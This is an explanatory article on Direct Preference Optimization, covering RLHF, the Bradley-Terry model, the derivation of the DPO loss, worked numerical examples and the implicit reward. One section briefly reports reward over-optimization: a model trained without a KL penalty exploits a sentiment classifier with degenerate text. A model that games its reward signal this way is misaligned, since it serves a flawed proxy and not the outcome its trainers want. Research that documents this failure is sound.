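# Direct Preference Optimization: the loss, the implicit reward, and its use to shape a model's style

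## What training on preferences means, and how it was done before DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for changing how a language model answers. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and moves the model towards the better answer and away from the worse. "Better" means whatever the person marking the pairs meant by it, such as more accurate, funnier or ruder. Researchers at Stanford published DPO in May 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to turn its text predictors into assistants. Most of the ideas needed to understand DPO come from earlier work, because it keeps RLHF's goal and its assumption about how people choose. But DPO trains directly on the pairs instead of first training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

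### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is then a product. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

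where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the current one. The symbol $\pi$ is the model, seen as a probability distribution over all the answers it could give. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a distribution over actions a policy, and they use the same word for a language model in training.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.01. For five hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each, the product is about $10^{-151}$, which is too small for the number formats these models usually use. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, here −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.61, which stays within a manageable range and has one term per token. Since every term is zero or negative, a long answer usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality. The log-probability alone is therefore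 a poor guide to whether an answer is good. Comparing it with the log-probability that a second model gives the same answer is more informative, and both RLHF and DPO rely on that comparison.

### Learning by imitation

A model fresh from its main training continues text and does little else. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on RLHF, shows one that receives the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, and then runs on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or stronger models write example answers $y^\star$, and training raises their probability by minimising

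$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that the sum usually runs over only the answer's tokens, so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

SFT works well for teaching a format, and a few thousand good examples can be enough. It is limited by its loss, which requires someone to write good answers and includes no examples of what to avoid. Judging which of two poems is better is easier than writing a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know of the misconception, but one that faithfully imitated human text would assert it half the time.

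The same paper includes a direct test using pairs of forum-post summaries, with human judgements of which summary in each pair was better. The researchers took a model that had already been through SFT and fine-tuned it further on only the preferred summaries. This did not improve the model significantly, whereas methods that used both summaries in each pair did improve on it. This suggests that much of the useful information lay in the contrast between the preferred and rejected summaries.

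### Preference pairs

Suppose someone asks a model why cats push things off tables. A plain answer might be, "Cats do this to explore objects and to get attention." A playful one might be, "Your cat is checking that gravity still works, and your favourite mug has volunteered." A judge picks one, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair.

The editor of a veterinary leaflet would probably choose the plain answer, and the maker of a comic chatbot the playful one. Their datasets would contain the same texts with the labels reversed, so training on them would push the model in opposite directions.

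Judges disagree even when they work from the same instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, hired about 40 contractors and found that they agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In an earlier OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked judges to pick the best of four texts. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random choice. Ouyang and colleagues say their models reflect the preferences of contractors mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, of the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions, and of the customers whose prompts they used. In this literature, "human preferences" nearly always means the preferences of similarly specific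 groups.

Ziegler and colleagues tried having labelers score outputs from 1 to 10, but gave this up because good labelers used the scale differently from one another and their scores drifted as the model changed. Comparisons were almost as useful and much easier to check.

### From choices to scores

Training needs a number to push up, and a pile of choices is not yet a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton note its long use in rating players and predicting winners in board games and sports. It supposes that every answer has a score $r$, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

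$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

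Lambert calls the model a useful approximation and "not a law of nature", and it has clear limits. If half the judges love the playful answer about cats and the other half cannot stand it, the model gives both answers equal scores, just as it would if no judge had a preference. It also cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### The three stages of RLHF

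Ouyang and colleagues set out the version of RLHF that became standard. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts, for which contractors had written the answers.

They then trained an explicit reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the layer that predicts tokens removed and one that outputs a single number in its place. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

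$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer 1 higher, the loss is 1.31. In a separate check, the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group, about as well as a second contractor would have done.

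The last stage is the reinforcement learning. The model receives one of about 31,000 further prompts and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes answers that scored better than expected more probable, while limiting how far any one update can go. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly, because the model's answers come from drawing discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through a draw. What PPO tries to maximise is

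$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

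The logarithm is the log-ratio of an answer, and the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over all possible answers, weighted by how often the policy gives each one. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes the divergence.

The cat question shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the two answers are the only possible ones, the reference model gives the playful one 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the playful answer and 0 for the plain one.

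| Share of playful answers | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.84 | −0.61 |

If the penalty for moving away from the reference model is low, the model scores best by being playful all the time. Under a high penalty, that would score worse than not changing at all, and a moderate shift is the better choice.

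### Why the penalty is there

The reward model is trained only on answers like those that the SFT model and closely related models produce. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, and an optimizer will find the ones it wrongly scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and no penalty. One continuation read "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier scored such text highly. With the penalty, the continuations remained ordinary prose. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty, which is that it preserves variety. Without it, the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

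The penalty also helps when training is meant to change a model's style, as it was in the first use of RLHF on a language model. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the most positive or the most vividly descriptive continuation, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model that labelers preferred to the original in 88% of cases for positive tone and 86% for description.

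An accident in the same project shows that the penalty has little to do with the direction in which the model changes. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but it learned to produce whatever the labelers rated worst. Their instructions were to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocent openings.

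The penalty does not protect against bad judgement in the labels either. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles, and the models copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted to measure.

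### The arrival of DPO

RLHF worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, SFT and PPO for the largest model together took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. But RLHF was hard to run properly. PPO in this form uses four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and one that estimates expected reward), has to generate fresh text throughout training, and is often unstable.

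Few groups outside the large companies managed to get RLHF working. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when DPO appeared, many were struggling to build an open version of RLHF, and most open models called "aligned" had only been through SFT. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on a well-known dialogue dataset, but found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat an untuned base model.

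The RLHF objective has an exact theoretical solution, which DPO uses to write the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the policy itself. This removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and leaves a loss on preference pairs that is about as easy to run as SFT. The paper's experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

DPO took some months to be widely adopted. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the delay to a lack of suitable data and the need for surprisingly low learning rates. Adoption began in earnest after a Hugging Face team released a model in October 2023, described in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). The team started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used no human labels. After SFT on about 200,000 dialogues, they applied DPO using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four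 answers to each of 64,000 prompts. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. They set β to 0.1 and used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, forty times lower than in their SFT stage. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. When they skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to the base model, it learned nothing useful from the pairs.

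Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times its size and was trained with full RLHF. The comparison probably overstates Zephyr's advantage somewhat, because GPT-4 grades MT-Bench and also supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr.

A month later Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied almost the same settings to their Tülu 2 models and found, to their surprise, that training remained stable at 70 billion parameters. The largest model's win rate on AlpacaEval, another test with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. Scores for knowledge and coding hardly changed, but the score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Their results also show how much depends on the starting model. On a test designed to draw out toxic text, Zephyr produced it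 64% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with DPO did so 0.5% of the time, although both were trained on pairs from UltraFeedback. The two differed in their base model and SFT data, and the Tülu model's rate was already down to 7% before DPO.

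## The DPO loss, derived and worked through

The DPO loss depends on the log-ratios of the two answers in a preference pair. Writing $h(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF, except that β times an answer's log-ratio replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective in four steps, using only the rules of logarithms and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

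### Step one: solving the RLHF objective

The first step finds the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Since the divergence is the policy's average log-ratio, both terms fit into one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ r(x,y) - \beta\, h(y) \big]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then join $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the logarithm:

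$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{u(y)} \right], \qquad u(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values for all the possible answers do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum fixes that. The sum is known as the partition function:

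$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The division changes the objective only by $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a true KL divergence, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues credited this formula to earlier reinforcement learning research, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control.

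In the earlier cat example, the reference model is playful 20% of the time, and the rewards are 1 for playful and 0 for plain. With β = 1, the playful answer has weight 0.2 × e = 0.54 and the plain one has weight 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. Their sum, Z, is 1.34, so the best policy is playful 0.54/1.34 = 40% of the time. Its objective is 0.295, a little above the 0.28 for a policy that is playful half the time. With β = 0.1, the factor multiplying the playful answer's 0.2 rises from e to $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the best policy is playful 99.98% of the time.

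### Why nobody could compute Z(x)

Z(x) is easy to compute when there are only two possible answers. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and computing Z(x) would require a reward for each of them.

Estimating Z(x) from a sample fails too. Z(x) is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, and the sample mean is usable only with an impractical number of answers. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculated that if rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then with β = 0.1 a usable estimate would need about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, which is more than $10^{40}$. Raising an answer's reward by 1 multiplies its weight in the average by about 22,000, so nearly all of Z(x) comes from answers with rewards about ten standard deviations above the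 mean, and a sample of any practical size will contain none of these.

The formula therefore describes the best policy without giving a practical way to build it, and by itself it could not replace reinforcement learning.

### Steps two to four: from the policy to the loss

The second step turns the formula around. Write $h^*$ for the log-ratio of the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward then gives

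$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Anyone who knows the best policy can recover the reward it is best for. The first term is the implicit reward. The second term is unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In the cat example with β = 1, the log-ratio is 0.70 for the playful answer and −0.30 for the plain one, and log Z is 0.30. Adding log Z to each log-ratio gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

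In the third step, this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\, h^*(y_w) + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, h^*(y_l) - \beta \log Z(x)\big)$$

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the two Z(x) terms are equal and cancel. The remaining log-ratios depend only on probabilities that language models can compute. In the cats example, the reward difference is 0.70 − (−0.30) = 1, so Bradley-Terry gives the playful answer a 73% chance of being preferred.

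DPO needs pairs so that Z(x) cancels. With a single scored answer, Z(x) would remain in the equation. Matrenok and colleagues got around this by replacing each reward with a rank, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. These ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards, so Z(x) has the same known value, $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, for every prompt, and training can use single scored answers. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version of DPO for rankings of more than two answers, where Z(x) cancels in the same way. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, says practitioners use this version far less than the pairwise one.

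So far, $\pi^*$ has been the ideal policy for some unknown reward. The fourth step replaces it with the policy being trained, $\pi$, and adjusts the parameters of $\pi$ to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. The standard way to do this is to minimise the DPO loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice, averaged over the dataset.

Training on this loss fits a Bradley-Terry reward model made of two language models, one of them frozen. If the fit is perfect, the policy is already the best one for the reward it defines, so reinforcement learning is unnecessary. This argument assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges' preferences, that the reference model gives every answer some probability, and that the policy can represent any distribution. A real network cannot represent every distribution, and all of its answers depend on the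 same parameters, so a step on one pair also changes the probabilities of answers that appear in no pair. Training on a limited set of pairs can therefore change a model's replies to new prompts, whether or not the trainer intended those changes.

### What a training step does

Write $m$ for the margin, the expression inside σ in the loss. Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's parameters gives

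$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\, \Big[ \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{raise chosen}} - \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{lower rejected}} \Big]$$

Gradient descent moves against this direction. The first term in the brackets therefore pushes the chosen answer's probability up, and the second pushes the rejected answer's probability down. Both pushes have the same weight, which equals 1 minus the probability that the model currently assigns to the judge's choice. A pair with a margin of 3, which the model ranks correctly and clearly, has a weight of 0.05. At a margin of 0 the weight is 0.5, and at −3, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, it is 0.95. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with the two answers swapped, which would put the most effort into pairs that the model already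 ranks well. The formula in the paper's main text is correct.)

The weight depends only on the model's ranking and the label, so, as Lambert points out, DPO treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. It also cannot detect a wrong label. If someone mistakenly marks the worse answer as chosen and the model ranks the better one higher, the loss treats that ranking as an error and gives the pair a large weight.

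SLiC-HF, a slightly older method, adds an SFT term to a ranking loss, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives as $\max(0,\, \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x))$. The ranking loss pushes with constant strength until the gap between the two log-probabilities reaches δ and then stops, whereas DPO's push fades gradually and never quite reaches zero.

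### A worked example

In this example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −48, and β = 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its log-probabilities are the same at first. After some training, they are −47 for the chosen answer and −53 for the rejected one. The log-ratios are then −47 − (−50) = +3 for the chosen answer and −53 − (−48) = −5 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (3 − (−5)) = 0.8, and the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.371. The last column below shows a policy that has moved the wrong way.

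| | At the start | After training | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-probability, chosen | −50 | −47 | −53 |
| Policy's log-probability, rejected | −48 | −53 | −47 |
| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.371 | 0.913 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

The starting model gives the rejected answer about seven times the probability of the chosen one ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). Even so, this pair starts with a margin of zero, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5, like every other pair, because the loss depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

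After training, the chosen answer is about 20 times as probable as it was and the rejected one about 150 times less probable. The policy now favours the chosen answer by about 400 to 1. The implied chance that a judge would prefer it is only 69%, because β scales the difference of 8 between the log-ratios down to 0.8. The pair still has 62% of its original weight in the gradient, so training continues to widen the margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so policy log-probabilities of −53 and −59 would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen answer would then be less probable than at the start.

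### What happens without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of DPO without the weight can make a language model degenerate. Removing the weight leaves two pushes of constant strength, which is what one gets by minimising

$$-\log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

This loss has no minimum, because a log-probability can fall without limit. Training can always reduce the loss further by making the rejected answer less probable, regardless of the effect on the rest of the model's language. The researchers tried this loss as a baseline called "unlikelihood". Given a forum post by a man whose girlfriend had not answered his messages, the resulting model began its summary with "girl" and then wrote "when" over and over. The baseline's output was mostly meaningless, which the researchers attributed to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities, so they left it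 out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments.

The published evidence on summarisation is two sample outputs, with no measured failure rate. The result is still easy to believe from the gradient, because the reference model is frozen, so it has no gradient and affects a training step only through the weight. Without the weight, nothing in the training keeps the policy near the model it started from.

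The baseline's name comes from an earlier method that works differently. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) looked at repetition in generated text. When their ordinary language model always picked the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They reduced repetition by adding $-\log(1 - p)$ to the usual loss for each unwanted token with probability $p$. This term falls from 0.69 to 0.01 as $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so lowering $p$ further reduces the loss very little. The DPO paper's baseline instead minimises $\log p$, which falls from −0.69 to −4.6 over the same range and has no lower bound. This baseline produced extremely repetitive text.

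Like the method of Welleck and colleagues, DPO lowers the probability of unwanted text and makes smaller updates as it succeeds. Welleck and colleagues used a fixed rule to pick out single tokens, such as those that had already appeared in the passage, whereas DPO works on whole answers that a judge has compared and measures its progress against a reference model.

### The training loop

An entry in a DPO dataset can be very simple. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used open implementation, gives the example of the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" as the chosen continuation and "green" as the rejected one. Training then runs as follows:

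```
# Once, before training
reference = frozen copy of the starting model
for each (prompt, chosen, rejected) in the dataset:
    ref_c = log_prob(reference, prompt, chosen)
    ref_r = log_prob(reference, prompt, rejected)
    store ref_c and ref_r with the pair
remove reference from memory

# Training
policy = starting model
for each batch of pairs:
    for each pair in the batch:
        pol_c = log_prob(policy, prompt, chosen)      # forward pass 1
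        pol_r = log_prob(policy, prompt, rejected)    # forward pass 2
        margin = beta * ((pol_c - ref_c) - (pol_r - ref_r))
        loss = -log(sigmoid(margin))
    average the losses and take one gradient step on policy
```

The function `log_prob` runs the model over the prompt and the answer and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. DPO trains on existing answers and generates no text, so a single forward pass gives the probabilities of all the tokens. PPO must generate new answers, which takes one pass per token.

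The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its log-probabilities for each pair once and store them. Lambert estimates that this saves about half of peak memory. *Tulu 3* (2024) cached these values for its 70-billion-parameter model and also ran the chosen and rejected answers through the model separately, whereas the usual implementation joins them into one larger batch. In a test of both changes on Llama 3.1, the training losses were nearly identical to those of the usual method.

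Some drawbacks remain. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that each pair becomes two sequences, and that the model processes the shared prompt twice unless the program avoids it. Caching also means the run must use one fixed reference model. Hugging Face's trainer can update the reference model during training, but not with caching.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for most experiments and 0.5 for summarisation, with batches of 64 and a learning rate that rose to $10^{-6}$ over the first 150 steps. Hugging Face's trainer still defaults to β = 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, though the general default learning rate in the company's software is fifty times higher. During a run, the trainer records the average margin and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, which shows whether the model is learning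 to rank the training pairs.

### How DPO differs from SFT on the chosen answers

A simpler way to use the same dataset is to discard the rejected answers and apply SFT to the chosen ones. The gradient for each example is then $-\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$. It keeps DPO's push towards the chosen answer, but has no push away from the rejected one, no reference model, and no weight that shrinks as the model improves. SFT therefore teaches a model to produce answers like the chosen ones, but not what distinguishes them from the rejected ones, as DPO does.

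Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, separated the two effects with a feature of style that is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta, used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer on their test prompts. They trained copies of it on answers with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
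| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings moved the model down towards three. DPO with the same chosen answers moved it far in the other direction, until it made nearly every word a heading, even though no answer in the training set had more than three. The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. SFT didn't reproduce the number of headings exactly either. When the examples had nine, the output had almost 25.

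The same pattern appears with general quality. Geng and colleagues removed from the UltraFeedback dataset all answers by models roughly as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from imitating weaker models. DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. Matrenok and colleagues found a larger gap between SFT and DPO on programming problems. Their starting model's average pass rate of 20.9% fell to 18.8% after SFT on correct solutions and rose to 30.2% after DPO. Their own method, which trains on single scored answers, reached 32.7%.

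A result by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain why DPO can overshoot its examples. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose that the dataset draws the two independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

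This holds even if the judges do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so if an answer is chosen twice as often as it is rejected, its reference probability is multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling. Training usually stops well short of this minimum but moves toward it.

The formula also shows when the difference from SFT disappears. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave $\pi_w$, the target distribution of SFT on the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues found that DPO also essentially reduces to SFT when the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating the rejected ones. At the start of training, all pairs have equal weight. Pushing down the model's answers in proportion to how often it gives them then has no effect on average, because their probabilities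 must still add up to 1, so only the push towards the chosen answers remains.

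## The implicit reward and how well it judges text

A model trained with DPO can also score text. The score of an answer is its implicit reward,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\, h(y)$$

where $h(y)$ is again the log-ratio, the answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The reward is positive if the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, negative if it gives a lower one, and zero if the two agree. In the worked example above, where β was 0.1, the trained policy had log-ratios of +3 and −5 for the chosen and rejected answers, so their implicit rewards were 0.3 and −0.5.

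The quality of these scores matters because researchers use the implicit reward to label new pairs or pick the best of several answers, without training a separate reward model. The implicit reward also shows what the policy has learned from its training pairs, because the policy is the optimal one for that reward. If the reward favours the wrong feature of the text, the policy does too.

### Reading the reward off two models

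Anyone who can run the trained model and the reference model can compute the reward, using the same log-probabilities as the training loop. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO returns these rewards alongside the loss. For a given pair of models, β changes only the scale of the rewards, so it doesn't affect how answers rank.

The log-ratio also measures how SFT and reinforcement learning change a model's probabilities, so neither model needs to have been trained with DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states more generally that any policy is optimal under the RLHF objective for its own implicit reward, provided it never produces an answer to which the reference model assigns zero probability. A model fine-tuned on insults is therefore optimal for a reward that favours insults, so being optimal in this sense is not evidence of quality.

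An answer can have a high reward and still be very improbable. An answer whose probability rises from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-28}$ has a log-ratio of 4.6, while one that rises from 20% to 40% has a log-ratio of only 0.69.

### Which rewards DPO can represent

An explicit reward model can in principle give any score to any answer. The implicit reward has to come from two probability distributions, which looks like a restriction. Rafailov and colleagues showed that it costs nothing, using the idea of equivalent rewards. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

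$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

The reward stays equivalent if we add 100 to the score of every answer to the question about cats, but not if we add it only to the playful answers.

Equivalent rewards predict the same choices because $f(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. They also have the same best policy, because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the weight of every answer and the sum of those weights, $Z(x)$, by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. It is therefore impossible to tell from the judges' choices or the resulting policy which reward in an equivalence class was the original one, but this makes no difference for training.

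Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every such class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as long as β is positive and the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from any reward in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward stays in the class. The new reward equals β times the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference model, by the second step of the derivation.

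Each class contains only one such reward. If two of them differed by $f(x)$, one policy would equal the other multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be zero. In the cat example with β = 1, rewards of 101 and 100 give the same implicit rewards, 0.70 and −0.30, as the original 1 and 0.

### What the theorem leaves open

Implicit rewards are not comparable across prompts. Suppose one prompt has two poor answers with true rewards of 1 and 0, and another has two excellent answers with true rewards of 101 and 100. If the reference model splits its probability between the two answers in the same way for both prompts, the two pairs get identical implicit rewards. Explicit reward models trained on pairs have a similar problem.

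Zero is not a pass mark. As Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out, the average implicit reward of the reference model's own answers is

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

which is below zero whenever the two models differ. In the cat example it is 0.2 × 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.30, or −0.10. Filtering a dataset with one cut-off for all prompts would therefore remove some answers because of their prompts rather than their quality.

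The theorem also doesn't cover generalisation. It treats the policy as a table in which the entry for each possible answer can be set freely, and shows that some such table expresses the judges' preferences. A real network is trained on a limited number of pairs, and many different rewards fit them equally well. Experiments are needed to find out which of these rewards training produces and how it ranks answers that appear in no pair. In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues listed how DPO's generalisation compares with that of explicit reward models as an open problem.

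### The reward of a single token

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is one too. Suppose a model trained to be playful about cats scores the sentence "Your cat is judging you", with β = 0.1 and the following invented probabilities:

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 10% | 40% | 1.39 | 0.139 |
| cat | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
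| is | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| judging | 1% | 8% | 2.08 | 0.208 |
| you | 50% | 45% | −0.11 | −0.011 |

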